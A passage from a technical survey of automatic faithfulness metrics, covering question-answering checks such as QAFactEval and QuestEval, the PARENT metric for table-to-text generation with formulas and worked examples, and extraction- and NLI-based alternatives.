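The question repeats the summary's error. The answering model worked correctly in step 4, and a less accurate model that ignored the 15 years would have produced the right verdict on the phrase, so better answering models don't solve the problem. In the museum example, the question "When will the museum close for repairs led by Ana Reis?" would make "May" look wrong in the same way.

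Among the unfaithful summaries in CLIFF's XSum set, 44.8% of QuestEval's questions and 93.1% of QAFactEval's inherited an extrinsic error from the summary. In the CNN/DailyMail set, the figures were 9.1% and 11.1%, and another 17.3% and 34.2% inherited only intrinsic errors. QAFactEval's questions are 40% to 60% longer on average than QuestEval's, so they repeat more of the summary, including its errors.

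Inherited errors clearly hurt in some cases, but they only partly explain why these metrics reject correct phrases. On the CNN/DailyMail set, QAFactEval passed 92.8% of the correct phrases whose questions were clean, but only 65.4% of those whose questions had inherited an extrinsic error. On CLIFF's XSum set, where nearly every question from an unfaithful summary had inherited one, the corresponding pass rates were 65.4% and 63.8%. QuestEval passed only 15.5% of the correct phrases in GD21 even when their questions were clean.

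Shorter questions inherit fewer of the summary's errors but can be too vague. For example, one summary correctly says there was heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one possible answer in the summary but several in the article, so a model may reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", which makes Cambridgeshire look wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better questions would help by writing 2,186 of their own for 150 CLIFF summaries and using them in QAFactEval. For each phrase they wrote the shortest unambiguous question, the longest reasonable one, and usually some in between. For "a new hospital" in a summary about a building plan, the shortest was "What does the plan propose to build?" and the longest also mentioned a £3m boost from the government. None of the three lengths located errors better than the automatic questions did.

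Results improved only when the researchers used the human labels to pick the most favourable question for each phrase. They conclude that most phrases have a best question length, which nobody can know in advance. This is weak evidence for a best length, because choosing questions this way would raise the score even if they differed only by chance.

### Words that no question covers

Both metrics generate questions only about names and noun phrases. About a quarter of the wrong words in the three test sets fall outside these, and most of them are prepositions and verbs. In a GD21 summary about a flooded theme park in Derbyshire, the annotators marked "have caused" and "forcing" as unsupported, but neither metric would generate a question about them. Kamoi and colleagues left such words out of their test, which favoured the metrics. Between 13% and 21% of these words are punctuation marks,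 which matter little.

QAFactEval's filter also discards about 30% of the names and noun phrases because their questions fail the check against the summary. QuestEval loses under 5% because it generates several questions for each phrase. If QAFactEval's filter drops right and wrong phrases equally often, its questions cover only half of the wrong words.

### Why QAFactEval still scores whole summaries well

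An inherited error does no harm to the verdict on a whole summary. It occurs only in summaries that are already unfaithful, and it pushes their scores further down. QAFactEval benefits from this. Fabbri and colleagues assembled it by testing alternatives for each part of the process, and the best combination reached a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on the validation data of Laban and colleagues' six datasets. They then replaced one part at a time:

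| Part | Best choice | Replacement | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | noun phrases | names only | 66.4% |
| Question generator | BART, trained on QA2D | BART, trained on SQuAD | 74.3% |
| | | QuestEval's T5 generator | 67.0% |
| Answering model | large Electra model | weakest of four others | 75.7% |
| Comparison of answers | LERC | word overlap | 71.7% |
| | | exact match of answers | 68.4% |
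| | | only whether the article has an answer | 73.3% |
| Filter on questions | used | not used | 73.8% |
| Score of 0 if the article has no answer | used | not used | 72.1% |

Without either of the last two parts, accuracy was 67.4%. LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of answers, rates how well two answers match, given the question and the passage. QA2D is a dataset that pairs questions with plain statements. The question generator trained on it writes questions of about 17 words, compared with about 10 for the other generators, and takes 80% of those words from the summary. Asking only about names works badly because a summary contains only three on average.

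The question generator and the test for unanswerable questions matter a great deal, while the answering model hardly matters, as Wang and colleagues also found with QAGS. Checking only whether the article contains any answer worked better than comparing the answers' words. A question that repeats most of a summary sentence has no answer in the article if any detail in the question is invented, so it is good at detecting errors in the sentence but poor at showing whether the phrase it asks about is wrong.

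The test for unanswerable questions also makes mistakes. A summary of an article on the rock group Twisted Sister includes the correct sentence "The band will perform two shows." The answering model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so "the band" scored 0. When Fabbri and colleagues forced the model to answer, its output was "Twisted Sister", which LERC scored at 0.80.

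The researchers chose QAFactEval's components on the same validation data they used for these comparisons, so 77.5% could be slightly too high. But QAFactEval averaged 77.8% on the separate test sets, ahead of the entailment metrics.

Kamoi and colleagues do not think this is a reason to prefer question answering. They argue that a long question joined to its answer has almost the same meaning as the whole sentence, so checking the pair is a weak form of entailment with an extra step that can fail. They advise designers to build on entailment directly.

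Fabbri and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds of metric are useful. They trained a small layer to combine the scores from QAFactEval and the entailment metric SummaC-Conv. The combination reached 78.3% when trained on FactCC's synthetic examples, and 79.5% when trained on a few hundred to about 1,300 human-labelled summaries from each dataset. Training either metric alone on the same labels brought no improvement, so each seems to catch errors that the other misses. Pooling the labels from all six datasets did not help either, probably because the right balance between the two metrics depends on the kind of summary. The gain is less than two points, and a user would need their own labelled examples to get it.

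### Questions from large language models

Large language models avoid most of the answering mistakes found in QAGS. *LongSumEval* includes "why" and "how" questions, which older question generators rarely produced. Three raters found that 98% of 450 questions had an answer in the document and that 99% of the substantive answers were consistent with it. However, they judged that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address.

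Agreement with human judgments has improved less than the quality of the generated questions and answers. On the QAGS summaries from CNN/DailyMail, *LongSumEval*'s consistency score had a Kendall correlation of up to 0.311 with human labels, compared with 0.173 for QuestEval. The gap was smaller on the XSum summaries (0.203 against 0.182) and on summaries of Reddit posts (0.252 against 0.245). The paper's headline figure of 0.683 on SummEval, against QuestEval's 0.567, appears to measure how well the metric ranks 16 systems, because the published correlations are all multiples of 1/120 and 16 systems form 120 pairs.

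*LongSumEval* also returns a list of errors, each with the question, the summary's answer and the document's answer. Kamoi and colleagues found this kind of output unreliable, and the *LongSumEval* evaluation does not compare it with human annotations of which words are wrong. When a model revised low-scoring summaries using this feedback, their consistency scores rose by 28% to 47%. But the same metric produced both the feedback and the scores, and summaries picked for low scores tend to score higher on a second measurement anyway.

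A language model can also replace just one component. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) is a metric like QAFactEval for plain-language summaries of medical research, and it uses Llama 3.1, an open model, to choose the phrases to ask about. Its ROC AUC on the main test was 0.964, the same as QAFactEval's. Replacing Llama with an older phrase extractor gave 0.960 and replacing it with GPT-4o gave 0.972, and neither difference was statistically significant. Scoring one sentence at a time mattered far more, since scoring whole summaries at once lowered the AUC to 0.847. The unfaithful summaries in this test were easy to spot because GPT-4o had falsified every sentence in them. The metric's failures still included questions with no answer.

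Yes/no questions avoid the problem of comparing differently worded answers. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025), GPT-3.5 wrote such questions and an answer key for summaries of 6,370 BBC articles. When it answered its own questions from the same summary, it matched its key only 83% to 87% of the time, depending on the summariser. Summaries that a program made by copying two sentences from the article scored 0.80 for consistency, although copied sentences are almost always faithful. Having GPT-3.5 list the summary's facts and check each against the article was more reliable, with 87% to 94% on the equivalent self-check. Newer models should make fewer errors, but the self-check takes little computation and works with any model.

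Even with these changes, a question can still inherit an error. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a drawback of question-answer pairs, and adds that one pair can contain several facts without showing which is wrong. The paper prefers having a language model describe each error in its own words, though the best model tested reached an F1 of only 0.67.

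Question-answering researchers call the underlying problem a false presupposition, and they usually address it by having the model list what a question takes for granted and check each item. In the matchbox example, this would expose the 15 years. But *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) warns that weak checks of this kind make answers to ordinary questions worse.

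Cattan and colleagues address the cause by making each question so small that it is unlikely to contain an error. Each question keeps one verb, or one noun for an event, and replaces everything else with "someone" or "something". In one of their examples, a summary says that a man died of measles, while the article says that the cause of death is still unknown. An older metric tests the correct phrase "a post-mortem examination" with the question "What failed to establish how he contracted measles?" and marks the phrase wrong because the question repeats the measles error. The new method asks "What failed to do something?", and the article supports the answer "a post-mortem examination". It also asks "How someone died?", and the article does not support the answer "from measles".

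The answers can still contain errors. For example, the annotators accepted "Who was examined? A man who died of measles" as supported. Even so, the new method, which scores a summary by its share of supported question-answer pairs, matched people's judgements much better than the older metric. People compared 37 pairs of CLIFF summaries, saying which was more faithful and by how much. The Spearman correlation with their judgements was 0.73 for the new method and 0.2 for the older metric. These figures rely on human verdicts for each question-answer pair. When GPT-4o supplied the verdicts, the new method's correlation fell to 0.54.

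In this method, a checker reads the article and decides whether it supports each question-answer pair. This is entailment, as Kamoi and colleagues had recommended, and no model answers the questions. The question form may still be useful. When Cattan and colleagues had a small model turn the pairs into plain statements such as "John ate something", a checker's balanced accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points, although mistakes in the rewriting may explain some of the drop.

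## PARENT: matching a table description against both the table and the reference

The references make table descriptions difficult to evaluate, even though a table, with its facts in separate cells, looks easier to check against than an article. Many datasets pair each table with text written for another purpose. WikiBio, a widely used one, pairs 728,321 Wikipedia infoboxes with the opening sentences of their articles, whose writers had no reason to limit themselves to facts in the infobox.

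Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, asked crowd workers whether WikiBio's references mention only what a reader could infer from the table. By majority vote of three workers, 62% of the references are divergent, meaning they mention something more. This figure is rough because the workers often disagreed about what a table implies (kappa was 0.30), but Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020), in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, found about the same share, two thirds, in their own check.

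Dhingra and colleagues show the damage with the infobox of Michael Dahlquist, a drummer who was born in Seattle in 1965 and died in Skokie, Illinois, in 2005. The reference gives his name and dates and says that he was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The infobox doesn't mention Silkworm. Three invented descriptions start in the same way and differ only at the end:

| How the description ends | Supported by the table? | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
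|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | no | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (nothing after "was a drummer") | yes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The last description is the best because it is true and the most informative. BLEU ranks it below the one with the invented band, which shares words such as "in the" and "band" with the reference. ROUGE ranks it below both of the others. Both metrics penalize a description for leaving out Silkworm, which is not in the table, and give no credit for adding a birthplace that is in the table.

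PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) ranks the three correctly. For precision, an n-gram in the description counts as correct if it appears in the reference or the table supports it. For recall, each n-gram in the reference is weighted by how well the table supports it, so omitting Silkworm barely lowers a description's score.

### When a table supports an n-gram

PARENT's precision and recall both use $w(g)$, the probability that an n-gram $g$ is correct given the table. Dhingra and colleagues call this the entailment probability and propose two simple ways to estimate it, neither of which uses an NLI model.

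The word-overlap version, PARENT-W, collects every word in the table, including the names of the fields, into a set $\bar T$. The probability is the share of the n-gram's words that belong to that set:

$$w(g)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(g_j\in\bar T)$$

For the drummer, "Seattle" gets 1, "from Seattle" gets 0.5 and "Silkworm" gets 0.

The co-occurrence version, PARENT-C, uses a training set of tables and references to estimate how likely each word $v$ in a table makes a word $g_j$ in the text. It takes the highest of these probabilities for each word and then the geometric average over the n-gram:

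$$\Pr(g_j\Leftarrow T)=\max_{v\in\bar T}\Pr(g_j\Leftarrow v),\qquad w(g)=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n}\Pr(g_j\Leftarrow T)\right)^{1/n}$$

PARENT-C gives "wife" some credit if references often contain that word when the table has a field called "spouse", whereas PARENT-W gives it none. However, PARENT-C can also give credit to a word that is typical of a kind of table but not true of the table in question. A system that describes every Portuguese painter as living in Lisbon would get some credit if many of the training references mention Lisbon.

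### Precision, recall and the final score

Let $G$ be the generated description, $R$ the reference and $T$ the table. Write $c_G(g)$ and $c_R(g)$ for the number of times an n-gram occurs in the description and in the reference, and $p(g)=\min(c_G(g),c_R(g))/c_G(g)$ for the share of its occurrences in the description that the reference matches. The entailed precision for runs of $n$ words is

$$E_p^n=\frac{\sum_{g\in G_n}\left[p(g)+(1-p(g))\,w(g)\right]c_G(g)}{\sum_{g\in G_n}c_G(g)}$$

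An n-gram that matches the reference scores 1, and any other scores $w(g)$. As in BLEU, the overall precision $E_p$ is the geometric mean of the precisions for n-grams of one to four words.

Recall has two parts. Recall against the reference uses $w(g)$ as a weight, so that unsupported n-grams hardly count:

$$E_r^n(R)=\frac{\sum_{g\in R_n}\min(c_G(g),c_R(g))\,w(g)}{\sum_{g\in R_n}c_R(g)\,w(g)}$$

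A geometric average over the four lengths gives $E_r(R)$. Recall against the table goes through its $K$ records one at a time. For each record it takes the value $\bar r_k$, such as "December 22 1965", and finds the longest sequence of the value's words that occurs in the description in the same order. The length of that sequence (LCS, for longest common subsequence) is then divided by the length of the value:

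$$E_r(T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{LCS}(\bar r_k,G)}{|\bar r_k|}$$

The two recalls combine as

$$E_r=E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\,E_r(T)^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the table counts. This average is high only if both recalls are high, which Dhingra and colleagues needed in order to give low scores to systems that copy the table's values without making sentences of them.

Someone with human judgements can choose the $\lambda$ that agrees with them best. Otherwise, the reference's weight, $1-\lambda$, is its recall against the table, so a reference that covers more of the table gets more weight and the table gets less. Each example therefore has its own $\lambda$, which averages 0.6 on WikiBio.

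The PARENT score of one description is the harmonic mean of $E_p$ and $E_r$, and a system's score is the average over its descriptions. If a table has several references, PARENT compares the description with each and keeps the highest score. A single zero would make a geometric average zero, so PARENT replaces any component equal to zero with 0.00001.

### A worked example

Take a table with three records: name, Ana Silva; born, 1960 Porto; occupation, painter. The reference is "Ana Silva was a painter in Lisbon", which is divergent because the table doesn't mention Lisbon. A system writes "Ana Silva was a painter from Porto". Using single words and the word-overlap version, its precision is:

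| Word | In the reference? | In the table? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | 1 |
| Silva | yes | yes | 1 |
| was | yes | no | 1 |
| a | yes | no | 1 |
| painter | yes | yes | 1 |
| from | no | no | 0 |
| Porto | no | yes | 1 |

That makes 6/7, or 0.857. For recall against the reference, only "Ana", "Silva" and "painter" have any weight, and the description contains all three, so this recall is 1. For recall against the table, the description covers the name and occupation fully and half of "1960 Porto", which gives (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.833.

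The reference covers the name and the occupation but no part of "1960 Porto", so its recall against the table is 2/3 and $\lambda$ is 1/3. The combined recall is $1^{2/3}\times0.833^{1/3}=0.941$. The harmonic mean of 0.857 and 0.941 is 0.897.

A system that reproduced the reference, including Lisbon, would score higher. All seven words of its output are in the reference, so its precision is 1. Its recall against the table is only 0.667, but with $\lambda$ at 1/3 the combined recall is 0.874, and the score is 0.93.

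Here are some other descriptions of the same table. The last column uses runs of one to four words, as the real metric does:

| Description | Supported by the table? | Single words | Runs of 1–4 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Silva was a painter in Lisbon | no | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ana Silva was a painter | yes | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Ana Silva was a painter from Porto | yes | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Ana Silva was a painter from Madrid | no | 0.79 | 0.72 |
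| Ana Silva was a painter in Porto | no, only her birthplace | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| name Ana Silva born 1960 Porto occupation painter | yes, but not a sentence | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The bottom row shows why PARENT needs a reference and counts longer word sequences as well as single words. A copy of the table gets a perfect score on single words, but its score falls sharply when longer sequences are counted, because almost none of them appear in the reference.

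PARENT also works as intended on the sentence with Madrid, which is in neither text and gets the lowest score of the five sentences. But the true description with Porto scores well below the unsupported one with Lisbon. Dhingra and colleagues accept this in a footnote, arguing that a system that sees only the table is very unlikely to invent the same extra detail as the reference, such as "Silkworm" for the drummer's infobox, so a match with the reference is safe to count as correct.

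That was a reasonable assumption for systems trained only on tables and their descriptions. It is weaker for a model pretrained on Wikipedia, which may have been trained on the reference sentence itself. Because of this concern, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) pretrained a second version of their model on books alone for *ToTTo*, a dataset of Wikipedia tables. A pretrained model that had memorized Silkworm would get full credit for it. Yet Dhingra and colleagues told their own human judges to count any information missing from the table against a sentence, even if it was true.

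### Which value belongs to which field

The description "Ana Silva was a painter in Porto" turns her birthplace into the place where she worked. It differs by one word from "Ana Silva was a painter from Porto", and it scores higher because "in" happens to appear in the reference.

The word-overlap formula allows much worse errors of this kind. The set $\bar T$ contains all the table's words without recording which field each came from. Suppose a table has "born: 1965" and "died: 2005", and a description says "born 2005, died 1965". All four words are in $\bar T$, so every n-gram in the description has $w(g)=1$, and precision is perfect. Recall against the table is also perfect, because each value is checked separately against the whole description, and both years appear there. Recall against the reference falls if the reference gives the dates correctly, but it also falls for a true description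 that words the dates differently. If the reference doesn't give the dates, the swap doesn't lower the score.

Such errors are more likely when a table covers several people or things. Rebuffel and colleagues warn that PARENT is unreliable for these tables. In their basketball example, "James Harden scored 20 points" could get a high PARENT score if any player in the game had scored 20.

Paraphrases cause the opposite mistake. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) notes that the word "spouse" rarely appears in descriptions of tables with a "spouse" field, so a description can express that field faithfully and get no credit for its wording. Both precision and recall can then be wrong. The paper recommends adding a human evaluation when two systems have similar scores. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing words by their internal representations in a language model,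 but they didn't try it.

PARENT is also unreliable for facts that a writer infers from the table. One sentence in *ToTTo* says that the American footballer Roger Craig "finished his eleven NFL seasons" with 8,189 rushing yards. The table has one row per season and never contains "eleven", so the word gets credit only if a reference includes it. In a sample of 100 *ToTTo* sentences, 21 needed this kind of reasoning. A wrong count lowers the score only slightly when the rest of the sentence is right. One model wrote that a motorcycling season had eight grand prix races when the reference said six, but it matched almost everything else.

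A trained checker can learn to link values to fields. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) trains a language model to label each record as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list extra facts that appear in the text but not in the data. Precision is the number of correct records divided by the total number of correct records, incorrect records and extra facts. Recall is the number of correct records divided by the total number of correct, incorrect and omitted records. In the paper's example, a text about Marie Curie gets three of five records right, gives the wrong birthplace, omits the year of her death and adds two facts, so its precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/5.

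They make the training errors by altering data that is known to match its text, and one alteration swaps the subject and object of a fact. PARENT-W would give full credit for the words of a sentence with this error, such as "radium discovered Marie Curie". On synthetic errors made from WebNLG, a set of short facts with human-written descriptions, the best version of the checker reached an average F1 of 91.7% over incorrect, omitted and extra facts, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5.1 with a prompt. The checker was weakest on extra facts, at 81.3%. The test errors come from the same procedure as the training errors, which favours the trained checker, and 26 of the 180 examples the researchers inspected contained another, unlabelled error. They also report strong correlation with human judgements.

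### Agreement with human preferences

Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT on 16 systems that describe WikiBio tables. For each of 1,100 tables, crowd workers chose the better description in each of eight pairs, making 8,800 comparisons in total. The researchers told the workers to weigh naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together, then used a statistical method to turn each system's wins and losses into one score.

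The researchers measured the correlation between these scores and each metric in two groups. One group has four families of system: a fixed template, two basic neural models, and PG-Net, a neural model that can copy words from the table. The other group has 13 settings of PG-Net, all of them fluent, which differ mainly in how much they say and how accurately. These are the system-level Pearson correlations:

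| Metric | Compares with | Four families | 13 settings of PG-Net | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | reference | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU-T | reference, with the table's values as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| RG-F | facts extracted from the text, with the table | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| PARENT-C | both | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
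| PARENT-W | both | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

A developer who used ROUGE to choose a setting would tend to pick a worse one, because its figure is negative. PARENT-W is the best in the first group and ties in the second with RG-F, the strongest of the extraction-based scores. Those scores need a trained model to turn text back into records, while PARENT-W needs no training and works on any dataset with tables and references.

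The correlation of 0.912 is based on four systems. People scored the template and the two basic models between −0.28 and −0.12, and PG-Net at 0.40, so a metric gets a high correlation mostly by placing PG-Net well above the rest. By the standard calculation, a metric unrelated to quality would still reach 0.912 or more on four systems about 4% of the time. The paper's margin of ±0.03 comes from resampling the tables, so it doesn't reflect how the metric would do on other systems. The 13 settings are a harder and more useful test, because developers mostly compare similar systems. The correlation there is 0.763, with a margin of ±0.12.

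PARENT-W's untuned average of 0.838 is a fairer guide for a new user than the 0.913 that papers sometimes quote. The higher figure comes from choosing a single $\lambda$ to fit the same human judgements used for the test. Rebuffel and colleagues cite it, against 0.478 for BLEU, although they evaluate their own systems with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5.

Two further experiments removed parts of PARENT-W. Dropping $w(g)$, which turns precision and the recall against the reference into ordinary comparisons with the reference, lowered the average correlation from 0.838 to 0.168. Setting $\lambda$ to 0, which removes the recall against the table, lowered it to 0.328. Both are below BLEU's 0.478, so PARENT-W needs both uses of the table to outperform BLEU.

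PARENT's correlation also stayed high whatever the share of divergent references in the test set, while BLEU's varied a lot. Of the 13 settings, BLEU's correlation was lowest when the researchers kept only references that the table fully supports. Those references tend to leave out much of the table, so BLEU penalises a system for including more of it, while human raters do not. PARENT avoids this problem because it measures recall against the table.

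On WebNLG the references are much less likely to diverge. People had rated nine systems on 223 sets of facts for grammar, fluency and semantics, meaning how well the text agrees with the facts:

| Metric | Grammar | Fluency | Semantics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.576 | 0.719 |
| BLEU | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.838 | 0.796 | 0.853 | 0.829 |
| PARENT-W | 0.821 | 0.768 | 0.887 | 0.825 |
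| PARENT-C | 0.851 | 0.809 | 0.877 | 0.846 |

On WebNLG, both versions of PARENT are best on semantics, but they lead CIDEr-D, another n-gram metric that uses only the references, by only two or three points. The table adds much less when the references are good. For many of these examples the reference covers every fact, so $\lambda$ is 0 and recall against the table does not count toward the score. PARENT-C does better here than PARENT-W on average because WebNLG's descriptions reword the data more.

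### Single descriptions

The WikiBio and WebNLG correlations describe whole systems. To test PARENT on single outputs, Dhingra and colleagues took pairs of descriptions and measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the one a human judge preferred. Guessing would give 50%. BLEU matched the judge's choice on 55.6% of pairs, PARENT-W on 59.8% and PARENT-C on 60.6%. Only one person judged each pair, and the two texts often differed only slightly, so even an ideal metric would fall short of 100%, though nobody measured by how much. PARENT also correlated poorly with human judgments of single outputs in later tests of *Data-QuestEval*, the question-answering metric for tables. PARENT scores can therefore help to choose between systems, but they aren't reliable enough to decide which individual descriptions to reject.

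PARENT does even worse on tables that call for reasoning. *TaTa* (2022) covers charts and tables in eight languages, several of them African. Its annotators judged whether each description was understandable and fully supported by the table. Over three quarters of the descriptions that passed required a reader to combine or compare several cells. No existing metric that the researchers could test on single outputs had a correlation above 0.16 with these judgments, and a count of words shared with the table reached 0.05. They could calculate PARENT only for whole systems, and report that it did similarly poorly. *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (2025), which uses the same dataset, says that metrics such as PARENT do better on table descriptions because they consider the table. It cites Dhingra and colleagues,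 but their results come from biographies, which need much less reasoning. Researchers who choose PARENT because it correlates with human judgments, as *SPOR* (2024) does to test how systems handle new combinations of data, rely on the same evidence.

### PARENT as a training target

Rebuffel and colleagues used PARENT to train systems as well as to score them. They start with a model already trained to imitate the references and have it write two descriptions of a table, one sampled at random and one by always taking the most probable next word. The reward is the PARENT score of the sampled description minus that of the other. The training objective mixes this reward with ordinary imitation of the references.

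The results depend heavily on the weight given to the reward. With almost all the weight (0.9987) on the reward, PARENT scores rose well above those of earlier systems, but fluency dropped drastically and BLEU fell to less than half its previous level. A system trained to maximise PARENT can therefore score highly without producing readable text. With a weight of 0.9, however, one model's PARENT score on WikiBio rose from 55.1 to 56.7 (out of 100) and its BLEU score from 42.8 to 44.2.

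In a human evaluation on 100 tables, people rated 72.6% of that model's sentences factual, against 58.3% for the best earlier system and 32.1% for the references, so a system can be much more faithful than the text it learned from. But nobody rated the model before its PARENT training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

The reward also differed from PARENT in that the researchers left out recall against the table during training, because most tasks require a system to select from the table and because the calculation is slow. Removing this recall cut the correlation to 0.328 in the earlier test. Their paper also swaps $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ in the formula, so a $\lambda$ of 1 there means the same as a $\lambda$ of 0 in the original. Anyone who compares PARENT scores across papers should check both the value of $\lambda$ and which recall term it weights.

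### PARENT-T and the highlighted-cell version

PARENT-T drops the reference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, define its precision as the average of $w(g)$ over the description's n-grams, with the word-overlap formula, and its recall as $E_r(T)$ alone:

$$E_p^n=\frac{\sum_{g\in G_n}w(g)\,c_G(g)}{\sum_{g\in G_n}c_G(g)},\qquad \text{PARENT-T}=\frac{2E_pE_r(T)}{E_p+E_r(T)}$$

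This corrects the ranking in the painter example. On single words, the description with "from Porto" now has a precision of 4/7 and scores 0.68, while the reference, which contains "Lisbon", has a precision of 3/7 and scores 0.52. However, "name Ana Silva born 1960 Porto occupation painter" scores a perfect 1 for runs of every length, because sentence structure no longer raises the score.

PARENT-T's precision is also too low to read as a share of correct content, since words like "was" and "a" are rarely in a table. On longer biographies, five systems scored 33% to 44% on PARENT-T precision and 70% to 80% when people judged precision. But PARENT-T ranked the systems in the same order as people did on both precision and recall, while ordinary PARENT did so on neither. Some of the differences between human scores were tiny, such as 76.6 against 76.3, and the team that designed PARENT-T also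 built the system that came first.

Each example in *ToTTo* has a Wikipedia table and a few highlighted cells, and the task is to write one sentence about those cells. The median table has 87 cells, of which three are highlighted, so even a perfect sentence's recall against the whole table would be close to 0. Parikh and colleagues therefore calculate that recall over the highlighted cells only. Precision and the recall against the reference still use the whole table, so a number from the wrong row still counts as supported.

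The dataset also reduces divergence in the references themselves. Annotators took real Wikipedia sentences, deleted whatever the table didn't support and fixed the grammar. In a later check, people judged 93.6% of the references faithful. PARENT still missed a difference that people saw. Parikh and colleagues compared the model pretrained on books and Wikipedia with the version pretrained on books alone, using test tables whose headings were new to both. PARENT scored them almost equally, at 46.8 and 46.7, but human judges found 66.6% of the sentences from the books-and-Wikipedia model faithful, compared with 74.2% from the books-only model.

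## Other ways to check a table description

PARENT checks whether a description's words appear in the table but not which cells they came from, so it can give full credit to a sentence that assigns one player's points to another. Several other methods keep more of the table's structure. Most also work without a reference, but each needs an extra model that makes its own mistakes.

### Turning the text back into records

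*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) proposed extracting the facts from a description and comparing them with the table. It introduced RotoWire, a set of about 4,900 professionally written basketball reports, each paired with the game's statistics. The statistics are stored as records, each consisting of an entity, a type and a value, such as "Russell Westbrook, points, 50". A game has 628 records on average, and a report of about 337 words mentions only a small selection of them.

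Their extractor pairs every player, team or city in a sentence with every number in it. For each pair, it predicts which of the 39 record types connects the two, or that none does. From a sentence saying that the Atlanta Hawks beat the Miami Heat 103–95, it should label the pair "Miami Heat" and "95" as "points". A program labels the training data by matching the pairs in the human reports with the records for the same game. If a player had 8 rebounds and 8 assists, an "8" could refer to either, so the training accepts both types. The extractor was over 90% accurate on held-out data and found about 60% of the relations that the records support.

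Wiseman and colleagues derive three scores from the extracted records. Suppose that Duarte had 20 points and 7 assists, and Costa had 12 points and 9 rebounds. The reference is "Duarte scored 20 points and Costa 12. Duarte also had 7 assists." A system writes "Costa scored 20 points and took 9 rebounds. Duarte had 7 assists." If the extractor makes no mistakes, the scores are:

| Score | What it compares | Result |
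|---|---|---|
| Relation generation | records in the output with the table | precision 2/3, with 2 correct records |
| Content selection | records in the output with records in the reference | precision 1/3, recall 1/3 |
| Content ordering | the order of records in the output and the reference | distance 2/3, where 0 means the same order |

Relation generation measures faithfulness, and it catches the false claim about Costa that PARENT's word-overlap version would miss. Content selection measures informativeness against what one reporter chose to include, so Costa's 9 rebounds count against the system even though they are true. Content ordering counts the insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of neighbouring facts needed to turn the system's list of facts into the reporter's, and adjusts for length.

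These scores cover only what the extractor recognises. A remark such as "Defense was key for the Hawks" contains no record, so it doesn't affect them. High scores also don't guarantee a good report. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) treats a template system with built-in knowledge of basketball as the upper bound on relation generation and content selection. *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation* (2019) recommends that the number of correct records be close to the number in human reports, because a system can always increase its count by adding bare facts.

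Extraction takes more work outside basketball. The RotoWire extractor relies on every entity having the same attributes and on finding names by matching strings. Neither condition holds for WikiBio, so Dhingra and colleagues trained a new extractor, which generates the whole infobox from a biography, for their comparison with PARENT. Of the fields it produced, 43% were exactly right, and it recovered 31% of the true ones, for an F-score of 35.1%. The training data also trained the extractor to add facts missing from the text. For example, the sentence about the drummer Michael Dahlquist doesn't say where he died, but the target output for it includes Skokie, Illinois.

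Even so, RG-F, the F-score version of relation generation, nearly matched PARENT-C in that comparison, with an average system-level correlation of 0.758, though PARENT-W did better. The precision-only version averaged 0.697. Content selection averaged only 0.066, and −0.604 on the 13 similar systems, probably because it compares descriptions only with the divergent references. The extractor's mistakes presumably affect all systems about equally, which would explain how such a weak extractor can still rank them. But four of the 13 similar systems used the same extractor to choose among their candidate sentences, so the test on that group isn't fully independent. On single pairs of descriptions, RG-F agreed with the human choice 58.8% of the time, against 59.8% for PARENT-W, so training an extractor brought no advantage.

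### Turning the table into sentences

Another option is to turn the table into text and use an ordinary NLI model. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, insert each fact into a simple template, such as "[restaurant] is located in the [area]". They use a model trained on MNLI and don't train it further.

The metric checks entailment in both directions. To find omissions, it tests whether the description entails each fact. To find unsupported content, it tests whether all the facts together entail the description. In one example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The description, "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area," omits that Blue Spice is a pub and adds an unsupported claim about kids.

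| Premise | Hypothesis | Probability of entailment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| the description | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | omitted |
| the description | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | covered |
| both facts | the description | 0.11 | unsupported content |

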